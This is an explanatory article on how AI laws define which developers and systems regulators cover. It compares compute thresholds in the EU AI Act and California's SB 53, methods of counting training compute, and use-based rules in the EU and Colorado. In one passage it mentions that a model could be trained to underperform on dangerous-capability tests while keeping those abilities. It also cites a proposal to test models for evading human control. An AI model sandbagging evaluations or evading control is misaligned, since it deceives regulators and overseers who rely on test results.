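# Defining a regulatory perimeter for AI: which developers and systems an oversight agency covers

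## What a regulatory perimeter is and how a law draws one

A regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between the persons, products and activities that an agency may oversee and those it may not. Most regulated industries have one. In the United States, the Federal Reserve applies heightened scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, while the Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from record-keeping duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives both examples.

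A regulatory perimeter is harder to draw for AI than for banking, because the term "AI" covers chess programs, chatbots and software that reads eye scans, and a single model may pass through several companies before it affects anyone. Two laws recur throughout the debate. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers a wide range of AI products and the general models they are built on. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and covers only the developers of very large models. The perimeter determines which companies must answer to an agency, and therefore what the agency can find out.

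### The four parts of a law's scope

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides the scope of any law into four parts: what it regulates (material scope), whom it regulates (personal scope), where it applies (territorial scope) and when it starts to apply (temporal scope). The AI Act has provisions on each.

The EU AI Act's material scope covers AI systems and "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 2 exempts, among others, systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research. The Act's personal scope covers the companies that develop AI, the organisations that use it, and importers, distributors and product manufacturers. Its territorial scope extends well beyond Europe, because it includes foreign firms when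 people use the output of their systems in the Union. For example, the Act covers a company in Toronto whose software ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon.

Readers of a statute can easily overlook when its duties take effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated October 2026), an amending law postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 for one group and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So in December 2026, a company whose system plainly counts as high-risk may not yet have any of the high-risk duties.

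### Why "AI" makes a poor boundary

Schuett argues against setting the material scope of an AI law by writing that it applies to AI. The argument is based on six requirements for a good legal definition, drawn from EU and US constitutional principles and ordinary legislative practice. A definition should not be overinclusive, covering cases that do not need regulation given the law's purpose, or underinclusive, missing cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable (someone can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have) and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

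Existing definitions of AI do badly on this list. Many describe AI as machines doing what would require intelligence in a person, but "intelligence" is itself a disputed term. A definition based on achieving goals covers game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. It may also leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though a regulator would worry about such a car. Schuett finds that the definitions fail on overinclusion, underinclusion and precision, are debatable on understandability and practicability, and pass only on flexibility.

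Courts manage to apply many vague legal terms, but Schuett argues that "AI" is vaguer than most. Judges would also need a workable test for what counts as AI, so leaving the definition to them would only change who has to solve the problem.

Lawmakers can instead start with the risk they want to reduce and define its causes. These might be a technical approach (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). None of these is enough alone. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but their risks have little in common. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems built with a particular kind of machine learning.

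A later version of the paper applies this analysis to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Schuett considered the term "AI" in that draft an "empty shell" because the real boundary lay in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk applications. The final Act no longer defines AI by a list of techniques. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This definition still excludes some programs at the margin, since one that merely applied a clerk's written rules to loan applications would arguably infer nothing. But most of Schuett's point still holds. The broad term marks only the outer edge of the Act, and systems that pose minimal risk carry no specific duties under it, so the boundaries that matter to companies are those of the narrower categories within the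 Act.

### Triggers, duties and proxies

A trigger is the fact that brings a model, a company or a use inside one of these boundaries. The duties are what the law then requires. A legislature chooses the two separately, though public argument often assumes that covering a company means imposing every possible burden on it. In SB 53, for example, the trigger for a "frontier model" is an amount of computation. Developers who meet only that trigger must publish a high-level transparency report, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers who also exceed a revenue threshold have heavier duties, including a written safety framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

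The separation matters because the harm from a mistake in the trigger depends on the duty attached to it. Covering fifty harmless models does little damage if the duty is to send an agency a short notice, but it could keep a small firm out of the market if the duty is months of testing. Heim and Koessler (2024) rely on this reasoning in *Training Compute Thresholds* when they recommend a numerical trigger as an "initial filter". In their scheme, the regulator uses the number to choose which models to examine more closely, and the findings, such as the results of capability tests, mostly determine the safety measures.

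Nobody can directly measure a model's risk, which would be the ideal trigger, so laws use proxies: facts that are easier to establish and tend to accompany the risk. Bommasani and colleagues describe the usual form, the threshold, as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to anything above it. They acknowledge that risk varies continuously while a threshold is a single point, so a bank with $249 billion in assets escapes rules that cover a bank with $250 billion, although the two pose about the same danger to the financial system. They also note that a threshold draws attention to what people can measure, even where much of the risk lies elsewhere.

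Bommasani and colleagues compare proxies using three practical questions. The first is when the fact becomes known. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but can learn what a model is able to do only after training it, and how many people depend on it only after release. The second is how hard the fact is to measure, and whether experts agree on the method. The third is whether an outsider can check it. They point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. As a result, very few acted as if it did.

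Proxies also encourage evasion. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating the most advanced AI, compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They also point out that lawmakers can disagree about which models to target before they choose a proxy. "Frontier AI" may mean whatever models are currently the most advanced, a group whose membership changes every few months, or every model above a certain level of danger, a group that only grows. A trigger that suits one of these aims will fit the other less well over time.

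One remedy is to allow exceptions when the proxy misclassifies a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a first indication, if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. A model built only to transcribe speech could pass that test with ten times as much computation, but the Commission would still treat it as outside the class because it can do only one narrow task. Such exceptions require somebody to examine the individual case.

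The triggers in use or under serious discussion fall into four families.

- A compute trigger covers a model, and through it the developer, once training has used more than a stated number of operations.
- A use trigger covers an AI system because of the task people give it, such as screening job applicants, whatever the size of the model inside.
- A company trigger covers a firm because of a fact about the firm, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research.
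- A capability or designation trigger covers a model because tests show what it can do, or because an authority has formally named the model or its developer.

Laws can combine them, as SB 53 does with computation and revenue.

### From developer to affected person

Each of these triggers has to apply to a particular person or organization, and an AI product usually involves several. The first is the developer, which trains a model. The AI Act's nearest term is "provider", a person or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The developer may keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or it may publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, which makes the model "open-weight".

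The next company may be a downstream modifier, which changes another developer's model, most often by training it further on its own data. Other firms build the model into a product without changing it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The last party is the affected person, such as a job applicant, patient or borrower, about whom the system produces a score or a recommendation. That person may never have dealt with any of the companies further up the chain.

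One firm can hold several of these positions. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model and uses it on its own patients is both developer and deployer. Knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. The developer knows how it trained the model and what it tested, while the deployer knows what the model is doing day to day and whom it affects. Companies in the middle depend on documents from those earlier in the chain, which is the reason the Commission gives for requiring developers of general-purpose models to supply them. Bommasani and colleagues note that the developer of an open model, in turn, may have no idea how people are using it. If a law covers only one end of the chain, companies outside its reach will hold some of the facts the regulator needs.

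### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as one multiplication. Chip speed is a different measure, the number of operations per second, though it often has nearly the same abbreviation. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

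For many language models there is a simple estimate, which the Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the developer trains the model on. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

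Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because the company published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama Team (2024) reported the same number in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. About 200,000 A100 chips running at top speed would take a week to do that much computation. The number is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 for its most heavily regulated class of model, and well under half of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent, and an error of that size in either direction would not move this model across either threshold.

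The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design that uses only a fraction of the parameters at a time. For these, the convention, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows, is to count only the active parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token is counted as having 50 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores, needs a separate count because producing the attempts also takes operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds these up separately. A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached.

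The same model can have a different size under different rules, depending on which computation developers must count. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The AI Act also counts computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler, writing in 2024, would have counted only the initial large run, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1 per cent.

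### Four example firms

Four invented firms will serve as test cases for each way of drawing the perimeter.

- Firm A is a large AI laboratory with billions of dollars in annual revenue. Training its newest model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for, say, 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens.
- Firm B is a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue. It has trained one general-purpose model, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
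- Firm C is a bank. It screens loan applications with a small model whose training compute is far below any threshold in the AI Act or SB 53.
- Firm D sells an application built on an open-weight model. It did not train the original, but it has trained the model further for its own product.

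## The case for covering models above a training-compute threshold

A compute trigger would cover Firm A and Firm B because of the number of operations used to train their models, regardless of their revenue or customers. Officials and legislators in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels all chose such a trigger in 2023 and 2024. Heim and Koessler, in their paper, and Pistillo and colleagues, in the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), defend it most fully. They accept that compute does not measure danger, but argue that it is the best fact available for deciding which models a regulator should examine first.

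### Why compute makes a useful trigger

The argument starts with the finding that a language model's "loss" falls fairly regularly as developers use more training compute, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Loss measures the model's errors in predicting the next piece of text, which is the task it is trained on. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can also do more harm, because people may misuse it and because more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler concede that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

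The link between loss and capability is especially uneven. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues treat such jumps as a reason to watch the largest models, which are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before and that tests designed for known abilities may miss. Some researchers attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. But people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

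Compute also has practical advantages over testing what a model can do. It is a single number that anyone can compare across models, whereas evaluators have no standard set of tests and may reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities while leaving those abilities intact. Escaping a rule by cutting training compute requires a greater sacrifice, because it produces a weaker model if the algorithms stay the same. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion and regard it as gradual progress across the field.

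A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a regulator can use a compute threshold to require protection against theft during training, before the model is finished. Capability tests come too late to trigger that requirement.

Outsiders can, in principle, check a developer's training-compute figure. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing its data or the design of its model. Procedures for such checks are still undeveloped. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists several methods, including a register of large computing clusters, identity checks on large cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could also look for models that perform suspiciously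 well for their declared compute. However, according to the study, it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand cloud companies' data. A developer that owns its data centres also has no cloud company that could confirm its figure.

A high threshold also exempts most small developers and university researchers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Those figures assume a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and exclude staff and earlier experiments. They also go out of date, because the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years. A fixed threshold therefore gradually covers companies with smaller budgets.

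### A filter that leads to closer examination

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as an initial filter, because they expect many models above any given threshold to turn out to be harmless. They argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter the duties that depend on it should be. Crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. A few precautions, such as securing the model against theft, can also start at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

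Other regulators already use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and examines the site more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society.

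Heim and Koessler would leave training compute out of most AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, copyright problems arise with models of any size, and a court deciding who should pay for an injury has no reason to consider training compute. Some dangerous models are also small, such as MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that Pistillo and colleagues cite. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. In some scientific fields, training takes so little compute that no workable threshold would cover the dangerous models.

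The case for a compute threshold is therefore strongest for large general-purpose models and for duties that mainly produce information. It weakens as legislators impose more expensive duties based on the threshold alone.

### Where to place the threshold

The right threshold depends on which models the regulator wants to cover. Heim and Koessler describe three places to set it relative to the frontier, which in mid-2024 they put at 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

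- A threshold above the frontier, then 10^26 to 10^27, covers only models larger than any yet built. These are the hardest to predict and very few companies can train them, but the regulator may miss existing models that are already dangerous.
- A threshold at the frontier lets the regulator check developers' own assurances about their current best models.
- A threshold below the frontier, then 10^24 to 10^25, gives a margin of safety. It is also the likeliest to burden companies whose models later prove harmless.

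These positions move as models grow. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. If that figure is right, a threshold of 10^25, once at the frontier, is now one-hundredth of the frontier level and lower than even the most cautious of the three positions.

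One reason to set the threshold low is that developers can improve a model after its main training run by training it further, giving it tools or prompting it better. Pistillo and colleagues report that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A regulator worried about what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do might therefore set the threshold at 10^25. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that open-weight models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties, because other people can continue training them and the developer cannot recall them.

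The regulator's workload is a reason to set the threshold higher. By the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote, more than 200 models had exceeded 10^23 operations, up from two in 2017. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, advise targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

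### Two American attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training or planning such models, report how they protected the trained parameters, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

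As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached the order's general threshold. Its duties were almost all reporting requirements, so the order came close to their idea of a filter. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025, which left in doubt a detailed reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, set thresholds for both compute and cost. As amended, it defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where that computation cost more than $100 million at the prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

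The cost test was meant to keep the bill from spreading to smaller companies as chips became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test, rather than the number of operations, would have determined which models the bill covered. If the price of computation halved, a developer could have trained a model with about 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. A cost test thus protects small developers but exempts larger and larger models as computation becomes cheaper.

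### How the EU trigger works

The EU's AI Act has the most developed compute trigger in force, and it applies in stages. A developer must first determine whether its model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the first indication is that training used more than 10^23 operations, a test that also covers models that generate images or video from text. The number comes from a recital, one of the explanatory passages that open an EU law, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The Commission examined eight models of roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

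An earlier draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that several of its smaller examples, which were research models from universities and non-profit groups, did not represent the models the Act was aimed at. Some models above the threshold do not count as general-purpose, and a model below it still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties.

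The heavier duties apply to systemic-risk models. The legal test for this class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the Act as consolidated in July 2026, retains that test. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so the provider of a model above that threshold has to show that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model.

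A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts, because they allocate computing resources in advance. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before that run, a developer would typically be sure enough that its model will meet the threshold, although nobody can test the model at that stage. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls short must keep tracking its total, since later training can take the model over the threshold. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider.

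A provider may contest the presumption in the same notification. It must provide evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, along with details of the model's design and training data. The Commission assesses whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question and considers how far the model exceeds 10^25. The comparison is with the best models at the time of notification, so a model that would have belonged in the class in 2024 may have a good argument against inclusion in 2026.

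If a model has high-impact capabilities, safeguards such as a promise to filter dangerous answers count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk but do not remove the model from the class. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially. If it intends to reject them, the provider has a right to see a draft decision and respond.

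Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties also apply to open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models (Article 52(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

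The EU's rule goes further than the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, because the duty to reduce risks begins at the threshold, before tests have shown what those risks are. They think the EU can address this by making the strictest measures in its codes of practice, which set out how providers may comply, depend on test results. If the measures were not graded in this way, the exact level of the threshold and the exact method of counting compute towards it would matter much more.

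### Counting the operations

The European Commission lets a provider estimate compute from the model's design, as with the 6 × P × D formula, or from its hardware. In one hardware-based example, training an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, just above the first EU threshold.

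Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 9 × 10^24 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, slightly over the systemic-risk threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider can use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer this close to the threshold could put its model above or below it by choosing between the methods.

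Deciding which operations to count is harder. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts cumulative computation, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Several kinds of computation are in dispute.

Synthetic data is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. The Commission counts the computation used to produce it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would count this computation only when the data depends on the current state of the model in training. They would exclude computation for data that a developer could reuse for other models, just as nobody counts the computation used to assemble an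 ordinary dataset.

A regulator must decide whether to count only the computation that produced the finished model or all the computation used to develop it, including failed runs. The Commission excludes experiments whose results the developer discards, reasoning that they improve the model only through what the staff learn. It also excludes calculations that a computer repeats to save memory. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that these exclusions create loopholes through which developers could hide much of their work. This concern matters most if the threshold is meant to identify companies capable of building dangerous models. There is less reason to count abandoned experiments if the threshold is meant to predict what a particular model can do.

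The most consequential dispute is now over whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler favoured counting only the main training run because fine-tuning then took little compute, scaling laws describe the main run, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that they would have to keep recounting. But Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, used about 20 per cent of its compute after the main run. They write that they would probably not have anticipated this shift a year earlier.

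A share that large can change a model's legal class. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations in the main run and a fifth of its total compute on reinforcement learning. The total is about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, but Heim and Koessler's method would leave the model under it. Generating the attempts a model learns from can also take far more compute than the learning itself. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that trained by playing against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for both generating the attempts and learning from them.

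Some of the Commission's rules for counting training compute could influence how developers build models. When a developer merges two trained models, it must add their training compute together, even though the result is rarely twice as capable. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and the compute that trained the large model does not count. A distilled model could therefore acquire many of the large model's abilities and stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

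### The EU trigger and the four firms

Suppose all four firms offer their products in the EU. Firm A's model, at 6 × 10^25 operations, is at six times the systemic-risk threshold, and the firm should have notified the Commission before the main training run. A large laboratory would struggle to show that its newest model lags well behind the most advanced ones. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 would not have covered this model, because both started at 10^26 operations.

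Firm B's model, at 2 × 10^25, falls into the same class as Firm A's, and would even if the compute estimate were off by 30 per cent. The presumption does not depend on the firm's revenue, which is $40 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the chips for the main run would have cost about $14 million, a third of a year's revenue. The argument that a compute threshold spares small developers therefore holds for this firm only if the threshold is 10^26 rather than 10^25. The firm's best option is to contest the presumption with benchmark results, but it must meet the full duties until the Commission agrees.

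Firm D did not train the original model, so the duties for that model normally stay with its developer. Firm D would itself become a provider only if its further training used more than a third of the original's training compute, and few companies adapting a model for their own product would use that much.

Firm C falls outside the rules on general-purpose models because its model can only assess loan applications. This would be true even if training had taken more than 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler would leave any discrimination in the bank's lending to rules that depend on how people use a system.

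## The case for covering uses

A compute threshold misses Firm C, the bank, but a use trigger would cover it before any of the other three firms. The bank's small model can lead it to wrongly refuse somebody a mortgage, while a customer of Firm A may use a far larger model only to correct grammar. Supporters of use-based rules argue that the harm AI does depends mainly on what people do with it. They want the law to cover tasks such as lending, hiring and policing, and to leave developers free to build and experiment.

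### Why harm depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or file. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email does not have access to. To block all such requests, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails, including ordinary marketing and office messages.

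Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story, then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They conclude that most defences belong at the point where an attacker uses the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for instance, work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

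Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions, such as training models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. The phishing example is consistent with that reply, since a developer who cannot recognise every misuse may still be able to do something useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to test the most advanced models for early warning of new abilities, such as automating a complete cyberattack, because they doubt that developers will look hard for dangers they cannot fix.

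Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered only very large and expensive models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

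Newsom still supported some rules on developers. In the same message, he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before it acts. A year later he signed SB 53, which also identifies frontier models by their training compute but imposes lighter duties. He therefore seems to have objected to SB 1047 more because it combined a crude trigger with heavy duties than because it covered models at all.

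*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. No single law governs how companies build computers, and the American law that helped the internet grow in the 1990s placed no burden on the internet's underlying protocols. If somebody attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker without creating special rules for making hammers. Laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trading already apply to people who use AI, so Perault would spend money on training prosecutors before adding rules for developers. He expects such rules to favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

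Andreessen Horowitz invests in the start-ups that would benefit from this policy, and its account of the history is selective. American law also regulates how companies design and make aircraft and medicines, because punishing the user of a defective aircraft would protect nobody. The comparison with hammers works only if a model, like a hammer, does nothing dangerous until a person misuses it.

The firm has since accepted some rules on models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have Congress punish harmful uses, but it also suggests that a federal office test models for abilities relevant to national security, including evading human control. Developers of base models, which others build on, would have to disclose basic facts about those models. The plan exempts "less powerful models" from disclosure. To apply that exemption, Congress would need a way to measure a model's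 power, which a use trigger does not provide.

A more practical argument for covering uses is that many agencies already understand the fields in which AI is used. A banking supervisor knows how lenders assess credit, and a medical regulator knows how to test a device. Legislators can build on that knowledge, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does. It treats insurers subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, and exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. It also lets lenders rely on the notice that federal credit law already requires, provided the notice contains the necessary information. An agency that supervised models by size would have to acquire this expertise or do without it.

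### How the EU defines a high-risk use

The EU AI Act sorts uses into several classes. Article 5 prohibits a short list of them, including some forms of social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

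Below them are the high-risk uses, which are lawful but carry duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can enter this class by two routes. Under one, the AI is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that must already undergo an independent check under EU law, or is such a product itself. Under the other, its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas:

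- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list specifies tasks within each area. In employment, for example, it includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but a company is not subject to the high-risk rules merely because its personnel department uses AI.

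Article 6(3) then exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work. Software that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their performance at work or their finances, so software that ranks applicants could not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

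The EU postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its definition of a high-risk use is the most detailed, but because of the delay nobody yet knows how well it works in practice.

### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

Colorado passed a comparable law, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers had to write impact assessments.

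That law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, which the EU's delay also reflected. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

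Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier act's impact assessments and relies mainly on notices, explanations and a right to human review. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January as the starting date.

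Its perimeter depends on three definitions:

- "Automated decision-making technology" processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a ranking, that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
- A "consequential decision" concerns a person's access to, or terms for, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services.
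- The technology "materially influences" that decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

The law covers only systems that meet all three conditions. It excludes advertising, routine scheduling, fraud prevention and tools that only summarise or draft material for a person to review. It also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

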